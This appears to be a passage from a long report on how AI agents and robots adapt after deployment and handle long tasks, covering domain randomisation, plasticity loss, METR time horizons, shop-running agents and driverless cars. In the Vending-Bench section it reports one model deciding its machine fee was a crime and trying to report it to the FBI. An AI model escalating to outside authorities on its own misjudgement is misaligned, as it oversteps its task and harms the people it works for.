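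| α = 0.1 | 0.09 N | 0.11 N |
| α = 0.5 | 0.01 N | 0.29 N |
| Latest measurement only | 0 | 0.50 N |

An α of about 0.1 works best here, but the best value depends on how fast the pads wear, which the robot also has to learn. After a sudden change, an estimate with α = 0.1 takes 22 days to close 90 percent of the gap. A robot that noticed several large errors in the same direction could start a new estimate, but it should save the old one in case the old glasses come back.

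### Training in many simulators

Engineers can prepare a robot for some changes before it leaves the laboratory. In domain randomisation, they train it in a simulator whose friction, masses, lighting and other properties vary at random, hoping the real world will look like one more variation. Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual version in 2017. Their detector, trained only on artificial images, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026).

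*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how OpenAI used the method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. Training began in a single simulated environment. A program then repeatedly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The program widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. When people chose the ranges, the real hand never completed half of a full scramble in ten attempts. After months of training with automatic ranges, it completed half the sequence in 60 percent of attempts and all of it in 20 percent, using a cube with sensors inside.

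In the same project, OpenAI encountered an unplanned shift when it retested an older policy on a simpler task, turning a block. The policy averaged 4 successes in a row, down from 19 originally, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed in the meantime.

Wider training ranges are not always better. A policy that can't tell which variation it is in has to behave tolerably in all of them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained a simulated two-legged robot for loads of up to 20 kilograms and floors from oily to very rough. It learned to crouch and walk on its knees, which they counted as a failure. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. As the range of object positions in training widened to 20 centimetres, the best model's success rate rose from 10 to 50 percent. At 30 centimetres it was 40 percent, despite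 more than twice as many demonstrations. With ten trials per setting, the drop amounts to one trial, so the benefit probably levelled off.

### Inferring the physics while moving

A robot that can work out which variation it is in doesn't need to compromise. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a four-legged robot to do this in two stages. In the first, a small network compressed 17 facts about the simulated environment, including friction, the load and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers for the policy. In the second, another network learned to predict those eight numbers from the last half-second of movement, which is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on carpet. The real robot updated its estimate ten times a second.

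In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials, compared with 62.4 percent for domain randomisation alone and 76.2 percent for a policy that received the true facts. Estimating all 17 facts directly lowered the success rate to 56.5 percent. Some combinations of facts have the same effect on movement, and the robot needs only enough information to respond. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 percent of its runs.

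Half a second of recent experience is enough for a policy to adapt when it was trained on the robot it controls. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) instead trained one policy on randomly generated bodies and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds, which could include earlier falls. In simulation, the policy was tested on ten robots it had not trained on, with progress towards a goal scored from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained for each particular robot averaged 0.99. On a real robot with a locked knee, it adapted by walking on the other three legs. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) trained a policy on up to 10 million body variations, and it also worked on real robots it had not trained on.

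### Generating harder environments

Varying environments at random wastes training time on ones that are too easy or impossible. Unsupervised environment design adds a teacher, a program that chooses environments to suit the agent's current ability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) treats domain randomisation as the simplest case of this method, in which the teacher chooses environments at random.

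Recent teachers look for environments where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between its score and the best policy's score. Suppose escaping a maze earns 1 point and the best policy always escapes if there is an exit. If the agent escapes an easy maze 95 percent of the time, its regret there is 0.05. If it escapes a hard maze 30 percent of the time, its regret is 0.7. In a maze with no exit, its regret is zero because no policy could do better. A teacher that looked for the agent's lowest scores would soon produce mazes like this. If the teacher and the agent reach an equilibrium, the agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret across all the environments the teacher can build.

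Nobody knows the best policy for every maze, so some teachers use the agent's own highest score on a maze in place of the best policy's score. A maze the agent has never escaped can then look impossible, and the teacher may drop it just when it would be most useful.

A teacher of this kind can vary only the features its designers allow. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes an older alternative, POET, which evolved environments and agents together. Language models can now write the environments. In *COvolve* (2026), one model writes increasingly hard environments as programs, and another writes policies to solve them. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes EnvGen, which adapts game environments to target the agent's weakest skills.

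Language model training provides some evidence that variety itself helps. *RLVE* (2025) trained a model in 400 environments with checkable answers, and the problems in each environment got harder once the model did well. Adding more environments consistently improved the model's results in environments it had not trained on.

### Updating weights on the job

Unlike these methods, which all fix the network's weights before deployment, test-time training changes them afterwards. In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues trained an image classifier to also predict how far a picture had been rotated. Given a new picture, perhaps blurred by fog, the program rotates it, adjusts its weights to predict the rotation better, and then classifies the picture. This needs no human label because the program applied the rotation itself. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues adjusted a language model separately for each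 puzzle in the first ARC-AGI test, training it on variations of the puzzle's own examples, and solved 53 percent of a public set.

Dai and colleagues did something similar with their real two-legged robot. It weighs about 19 kilograms, and they loaded it with another 15:

1. The robot moved for about 30 minutes under 20 different policies saved from its earlier training.
2. The researchers used the recordings to adjust a learned model of the robot's dynamics.
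3. The robot's policy practised inside that model, with no further real trials.

The original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on oiled plastic. The new policies succeeded in four trials with the load and five on oiled plastic. The table gives success rates from the researchers' simulated tests.

| Method | With a 15 kg load | On a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
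| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation with RMA | 70% | 95% |
| Estimating the load and friction, then retraining | 96% | 0% |
| Adjusting a learned model, then retraining | 97% | 99% |

The fourth method failed on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. When its data came from a single policy, the learned model wrongly predicted steady walking for another policy that fell over at once, so the recordings had to include varied behaviour. A robot also can't spend half an hour adapting every time someone hands it a parcel, so for everyday changes, inferring the physics within seconds is more practical, even if the result is less precise.

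### What a robust agent has to know

Each of these robots coped with a few kinds of change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can cope with a very wide range of changes must have learned a causal model, which describes what would happen if something intervened on each part of the environment.

A medical example shows why correlations are not enough. Suppose half the patients on a ward have an infection, and 80 percent of them have a fever, compared with 20 percent of the other patients. A patient with no fever then has a 20 percent chance of infection. The hospital then gives everyone a drug that suppresses fever. If infection causes fever, the absence of fever is no longer evidence about infection, and the chance goes back to 50 percent. If fever caused infection, the chance would stay at 20 percent. The original records fit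 both explanations equally well, so a doctor must know whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection to make the right decision on the new ward.

The proof works by asking the agent what it would do under many mixtures of changes. The mixture at which its decision switches reveals a probability in the environment, just as the robot's choice between two goals revealed how often its grasp succeeded. With enough of these switching points, an observer can reconstruct the whole causal model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may leave out weak causes.

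The theorem has strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. Diagnosing a patient qualifies, but treating one does not. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.
- The agent copes with changes to every variable that affects the outcome, including ones it cannot observe, and with every random mixture of those changes.
- Someone tells the agent what has changed. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could simply ignore the information.
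- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and those probabilities are not finely balanced in a way that hides a cause.

Richens and colleagues' later theorem concerns an agent with many goals in one fixed environment, while this one concerns a single goal in many altered environments. Neither explains how an agent could acquire its model. In the fever example, more records from the old ward would never settle the question. The agent would need an experiment, data from a ward where something had changed, or prior medical knowledge. Partial robustness requires much less. The walking robots needed only eight numbers, which nobody had to interpret, to cope with oil, mud and heavy loads.

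### Forgetting old skills and failing to learn new ones

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can lose what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a robot's model has two weights, and it grips dry glasses with force w₁ and wet ones with force w₁ + w₂. It trains first on wet glasses, which need 6 newtons. Starting from zero, standard training raises both weights equally, to 3 and 3. It then trains on dry glasses, which need 2 newtons, and this changes only w₁, to 2. The robot now grips wet glasses with 5 newtons and drops them. Weights of 2 and 4 would have worked for both, but training on dry glasses gave no signal to raise w₂. The usual remedies are to mix old examples into the new training or to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

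Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training a network on a long series of equally difficult tasks. For each task, they trained it to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, using 600 examples of each, then tested it on new pictures of those two kinds. Forgetting could not affect the scores because no test covered earlier tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of their study, reported that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, which is about what a network with no hidden layers achieves.

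Researchers used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train a simulated ant to walk, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. The ant performed worse after each change. The method eventually failed even when the friction stayed the same. The ant improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. A learning agent's own behaviour keeps changing the data it receives, even when the environment stays the same.

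In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near copies of one another. Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' remedy, restarts the least useful units with random incoming weights. A restarted unit has no effect on the output at first, so the network loses little of what it has learned. In one experiment, the method replaced only about one of the 512 units in the network's last layer every 200 updates, and the network kept learning as well as a new one. Adding a penalty on large weights also helped a lot.

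In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), changing the network's units reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agent still could not make good use of its past experience. It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models, because Dohare and colleagues used small networks. A systematic study of large ones would have cost too much. In their tests, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

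### Notes and weights

A language-model agent can avoid both problems by writing notes instead of updating its weights. It can record a fact after seeing it once, and a person can read, correct or delete the note. But the agent has to find the right note and use part of its context window for it every time, and some skills are hard to put into words. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

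Changing a model's weights can store such skills, and using them then takes up no context. But teaching a model a fact this way is surprisingly hard. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a small language model on short passages and then asked it questions without showing it the text. Training on a passage itself raised the model's score only from 32.7 to 33.5 percent. The score reached 47 percent when the model first learned to write out the passage's implications and trained on those as well. However, as it learned later passages, it did worse on earlier ones. A developer would also have to repeat its safety tests after each change to the weights, or trust that the earlier results still applied.

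### A world bigger than the agent

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the plasticity studies, thinks that agents will always need to keep learning. In 2024 he and Khurram Javed set out the big-world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the world is far larger than any agent in it. The agent can't store the best response to every situation, so it does better if it keeps adapting to the part of the world it is in.

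This can be true even if nothing changes. Suppose a robot can store only one slip rate and alternates between two kitchens, making 1,000 grasps in each. Glasses slip 10 percent of the time in one kitchen and 50 percent in the other. The best fixed estimate is 30 percent, which has a squared error of 0.04. An estimate that moves 5 percent of the way towards each new result has an average squared error of about 0.006. A robot that could recognise the kitchens and store two numbers would do better still. Sutton claims that the world will always contain more situations than an agent can store, however large its memory becomes.

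In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argue that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They think that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that it cannot contain discoveries people have not made. They want rewards to be based on measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than on a person's opinion of an answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof supports their argument about human data better than the one about long streams of experience, because a proof can be checked exactly and almost immediately. The effects of a health assistant's advice might take months to appear, and it might never be clear whether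 the advice caused them.

### Whether memory and retraining are enough

Others think that agents don't need to keep updating their weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that nothing prevented developers from building context windows of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. The best evidence for this view is how much models already learn in context, as the strongest ones did with the altered programming language in *ExplorationBench*. But a long context helps only if the model can use all of it. In 2025 the company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks.

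External memory has a similarly mixed record. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by preserving its reasoning and summarising old turns. But summaries can also lose knowledge. In a 2025 study of agents that maintain their own instructions, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues saw a model condense about 18,000 tokens of accumulated advice to 122. Its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it had scored with no advice.

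Retraining can be fast when developers update an existing model instead of starting over. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the usual practice is to discard the old network and train a new one on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it was training its suggestion model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day, each after about two hours of new data. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. This is effectively continual learning, although the company runs it centrally and every user gets the same model.

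Frequent retraining can therefore keep up with changes that affect everyone, such as a new version of a programming language, and notes can hold most of the facts about one workplace. The case for changing an individual agent's weights is strongest for skills that are specific to one place or body and that nobody can write down, such as how a robot walks with a heavy load. It is still unclear whether notes are enough for office work, because most of the evidence on them comes from tasks that last hours, while a new employee may keep improving for years.

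## Long tasks in software, business and the physical world

A job that lasts for months gives an agent time to learn, but also more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000. To complete 1,000 steps half the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.93 percent of the time.

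Errors build up similarly inside a learned world model, but a planner can discard a bad plan before acting on it, while an agent that has already sent an email or dropped a glass has to deal with the result.

### Catching mistakes before they spread

Few mistakes ruin a task immediately. Suppose an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but notices and repairs 90 percent of its errors, so that only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. It then completes a 100-step task 90 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task 37 percent of the time. It can work ten times as long as an agent that repairs none of its errors, with the same chance of success.

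Saving work helps even if the agent can't tell which step went wrong. Suppose an agent writes a 1,000-step program with a 1% chance of error at each step, and a test shows only whether the code so far is correct. If the agent tests only at the end and starts over after every failure, it needs about 23 million steps on average. If it tests after every 100 steps and saves the code that passes, it writes each block 2.7 times on average and finishes in about 2,700 steps.

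Neither method works on errors that the agent can't see or can't undo. If one error in 20 is irreversible, the agent's chance of completing 1,000 steps successfully can't exceed 61 percent, even if it repairs every other error.

Undetected errors can also damage later work. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

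A language model's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when the record of their earlier steps contained errors. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this problem.

### Planning in larger steps

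Reducing the number of steps an agent has to plan would also help. Russell's person, with nearly two trillion possible muscle actions in a ten-year plan, does not choose them one at a time. In the conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell imagined a 12-year-old who wants to understand the laws of physics. The child can plan to do a PhD and later break that down into taking courses and reading books. Russell considers our vocabulary a library of such actions, and he thinks we could not make long plans without it.

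Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the idea a standard mathematical form in 1999. They called a reusable multi-step action an option, and defined it by three things:

- the states in which the agent can start it
- a policy to follow while it lasts
- the probability of stopping in each state.

"Go to the kitchen" can start anywhere in the flat, follows a policy for walking and opening doors, and stops when the robot is in the kitchen. A planner can treat it as a single action, because the best value obtainable from options has the same form as in an ordinary MDP:

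V(s) = maxₒ [R(s, o) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

R(s, o) is the discounted reward that the agent expects to collect while option o runs. P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option ends in state s′, discounted for the time it takes. If fetching a mug takes 60 steps with four possible moves at each, there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences. If the robot instead chooses three options in a row from a set of ten, there are 1,000.

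Despite this saving, the best plan made of options may be worse than the best plan made of single steps. For example, a robot following the option "go to the kitchen" might walk past the mug it needs. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent with accurate value estimates does no worse, and may do better, if it abandons an option whenever another has a higher value. The end of an option is also a good time to check for errors. If the robot should be in the kitchen but detects a bath, it can conclude that something has gone wrong.

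It is much less clear where options should come from. One approach looks for bottlenecks that many routes pass through, such as doorways, and makes an option for reaching each one. This works in a building, but the equivalent bottlenecks in a legal dispute are hard to identify. A second approach trains the options along with everything else to maximise reward, but the options often shrink until each lasts a single step, or one grows until it does the whole task. A third rewards an agent for acquiring skills that an observer can tell apart, but these skills need not be useful, since a robot can fall over in many distinguishable ways. In 2019 Yuu Jinnai and colleagues proved that even with a complete model of the environment, finding the smallest set of options that makes planning fast enough is NP-hard.

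Language models have avoided much of this problem by learning human vocabulary. A model trained on many accounts of software projects has learned that people reproduce a bug before they fix it. But being able to name an action doesn't give a system the skill to perform it. A robot's plan can include "free the jammed drawer", but the robot still has to learn how to wiggle the drawer loose. Existing vocabulary also doesn't help an agent discover useful actions that people have never needed or named, and no general method for doing that exists.

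### Software and research

Software suits long tasks. An agent can read most of the relevant state from files, most commands have the same effect each time, and version control lets it undo mistakes. But some things remain hidden, such as what the client really wants, and the agent may have to learn the rules of an unfamiliar code base by running it.

The usual measure of how well AI handles long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The work must also form a single connected task, so a thousand separate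 one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks.

To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) rearranges this to give the horizon for any other success rate p, which is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model can do ten-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, but for 99 percent reliability the tasks must be no longer than 24 minutes. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

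*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated the measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra below. The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

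| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The recent numbers are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most human times in the November update are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10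 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

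METR's data also contradict the assumption that errors are independent. METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50 percent chance of success, all six would agree on only about 3 percent of the tasks. Much of the failure therefore comes from missing abilities or knowledge rather than bad luck at one of many steps, so trying those tasks again would not help much.

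### Why real research looks harder

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. The table shows the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without anyone stepping in, as The Rundown AI reports it.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

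OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between the two dates, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a 46 percent success rate would fall to 21 percent. The actual rate for the longer tasks is 35 percent. Agents may be repairing many of their errors, or researchers may be delegating only the long tasks that look manageable. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models.

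These results are far below what METR's horizons would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. According to Faisal's account of Naam's figures, the real tasks would take a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

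The gap is real, but part of it comes from differences in what each side counts. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and may need two hours for a task that would take a newcomer a day. Naam also extrapolated the estimates from a general index of model scores rather than taking them from METR's tests of the same models. Finally, impossible tasks strongly affect the 80 percent level. If more than one assignment in five rests on an idea that doesn't work, no agent can reach 80 percent at any task length.

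METR's tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult, because they come with complete instructions and a computer can grade them. When METR added tasks that depend on judgement, the models did worse. In one task, the models designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best models had been clearly below it.

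In that failure, the model lacks a clear goal, because nobody can write down in advance what makes a test useful. Hidden state, chance and unknown rules are hard to blame, since the model can read everything METR has published and nothing random happens. We could call the researchers' standards a hidden part of the state, but the researchers themselves may not know those standards until they see a design.

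### Running a shop

Running a business has a clearer goal, profit, but it combines hidden state, chance and unknown rules. Some customers and suppliers also try to take advantage of the business.

Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tried this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose products, set prices, emailed suppliers and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the shop did not turn a profit.

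Claude could have avoided several of the mistakes without any hidden information. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also gave discounts to staff who asked for them, although nearly all its customers were staff. The discounts are closer to the problem in poker, because customers had their own reasons for what they told Claude.

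When a model runs one shop for one month, we can't tell bad judgement from bad luck. A simulation can run the same business many times. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to manage. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476.

Every model broke down in some runs. Typically, a model assumed that an order had arrived when it had not, and acted on that belief. This is a hidden-state error, and an agent that allowed for a late delivery would have checked the stock first. In one run, a model decided that the daily fee for its machine was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The models rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a lack of memory space does not explain them.

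In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and most weeks were profitable. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claude had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less, because that agent approved most of the generous requests it should have refused.

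The agents running the shops still had trouble with rules they had not looked up and with people who lied. Claude was ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The law was certainly in its training data, so Claude failed to use knowledge it had, and experiments would have been a poor way to discover the rule. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters ran a version of the shop in their newsroom, they used forged documents and persistent argument to get goods for nothing, and the shop lost more than $1,000. An agent's success at running a shop among friendly colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how it would do among people who want to cheat it.

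### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots in homes face all of these hurdles except, usually, people who lie to them, and their mistakes can also cause physical damage. Robots have nevertheless begun to work in homes that were not in their training data. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in such homes, in tasks that could last 10 to 15 minutes. The model had learned from robot recordings made in about 100 homes, recordings of other robots, and images and text from the internet. It first puts the next subtask into words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements, so the subtasks are in effect options that people have named.

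A robot that looks quite reliable at single movements can be unreliable at whole tasks. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in place in 80 percent of its trials in laboratories it had not trained in. At that rate, a robot would clear five cups without a failure 33 percent of the time. If it could detect each failure and try once more, it would clear all five 82 percent of the time, provided it never broke a cup.

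The BEHAVIOR challenge, held in late 2025, showed that robots were still far from reliable at longer chores. Robots attempted 50 household tasks in simulated homes, with partial credit for partly completed tasks, and the winning team earned 26 percent of the available credit. The team had to deal with a simple kind of hidden state, because a robot can see nearly the same picture before and after it switches on a radio. They added a component that tracks the stage of the chore.

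In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a later model, π*0.6, had improved at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso by learning from its own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work the robot did per hour. The corrections matter because demonstrations by skilled people seldom show how to recover from a mistake.

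A robot can fail at the same task for several reasons, which its success rate does not distinguish. When a gripper closes on empty air, the model may have misjudged the distance in a clear picture, or the robot's arm may have blocked the view. The motor may have slipped by chance, or the object may have been softer than anything in training. Repeating the attempt from exactly the same position would help show whether chance was the cause, and giving the robot the object's true position would rule out both the blocked view and the misjudged distance. Most trials in real homes do neither, so their results combine the effects of all the hurdles.

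### Driverless cars

Driving is the physical task with the most evidence. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, as *Fortune* reported in November. The cars did this even though other vehicles block the view, pedestrians act unpredictably and no map is entirely up to date.

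A self-driving car can complete a trip that involves an enormous number of small decisions, each of which could go wrong, because nearly all its errors are small and visible. If it drifts a few centimetres to the left, its sensors detect this within a fraction of a second and it steers back. It can also stop safely in many situations it can't interpret, at least on a city street.

On November 11, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several drove into a section closed for roadworks and one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that there were no collisions. The company suspended driverless freeway trips across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running in cities.

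The two findings are compatible because crash statistics mostly reflect common situations, and closed freeways are rare. The cars had also caused no crashes there, so these incidents would not have changed the 82 percent figure even if they had happened before June. The record is still too short to compare death rates with confidence. American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would involve only three or four (by the rule of three, a similar limit applies to accidents that have not happened yet).

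The public reports don't show which hurdle the cars failed at. They may not have recognised the cones and signs, which would be a failure of perception. They may have recognised them but not known that the whole road was closed beyond the next bend, which is hidden state. Or they may have lacked a rule for this situation, such as that a patrol car driving slowly across several lanes means "stay behind me". The car that tried to go round the patrol vehicles must have detected them as obstacles, which suggests that it lacked the rule, although this is an inference from one incident.

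### Missing what is in plain sight

Hidden state and failures of perception need different remedies. When a cupboard door hides a mug, the mug is not in the picture, and the robot has to open the door. In a failure of perception, the picture contains the information but the model does not extract it, so looking again from the same place may not help.

In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They included only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The best five of the 18 models they tested got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The average for these five fell to 86 percent when they counted a question as correct only if the model consistently answered it correctly over repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

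Five independent tries at 97 percent would produce the same drop, since 0.97⁵ is also 86 percent. If each model had always answered the same questions correctly and the others incorrectly, repetition would have made no difference. The models therefore make some errors only some of the time, and a long task gives those errors many chances to appear. A user who has seen a model answer correctly once cannot assume that it will do so again at step 40.

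Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text. Reasoning cannot supply a detail that the model's visual system did not pass on. An agent that checks its work by looking at it may also repeat the mistake, which limits its ability to correct errors.

Some visual errors recur in every trial and across several models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes look to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each said in all three trials that the person was looking at the viewer. Most errors are less widely shared. *HumanVQA* (2026) found 518 visual questions that at least 85 percent of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of them, and there were only two that nine or more models got wrong. A second model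 could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, though not the one about the eyes. On 18 other questions in the study, all eleven models were right but at most half of the people were.

Even in tests designed for vision, a model may give a wrong answer for some other reason. *HumanSightBench* acknowledges that its selection of questions does not isolate perception, and gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a model answered correctly but pointed to the wrong part of the picture. A more direct test would give the model an accurate written description of the picture and ask the same question. If it now answers correctly, it had probably failed to see something, and if it is still wrong, its reasoning or knowledge is at fault. Engineers could test the freeway incidents in the same way, by replaying the recordings in a simulator with every cone, sign and patrol car correctly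 labelled. A car that still drove into the closure would need better rules or a better guess about what lay round the bend, rather than new cameras.
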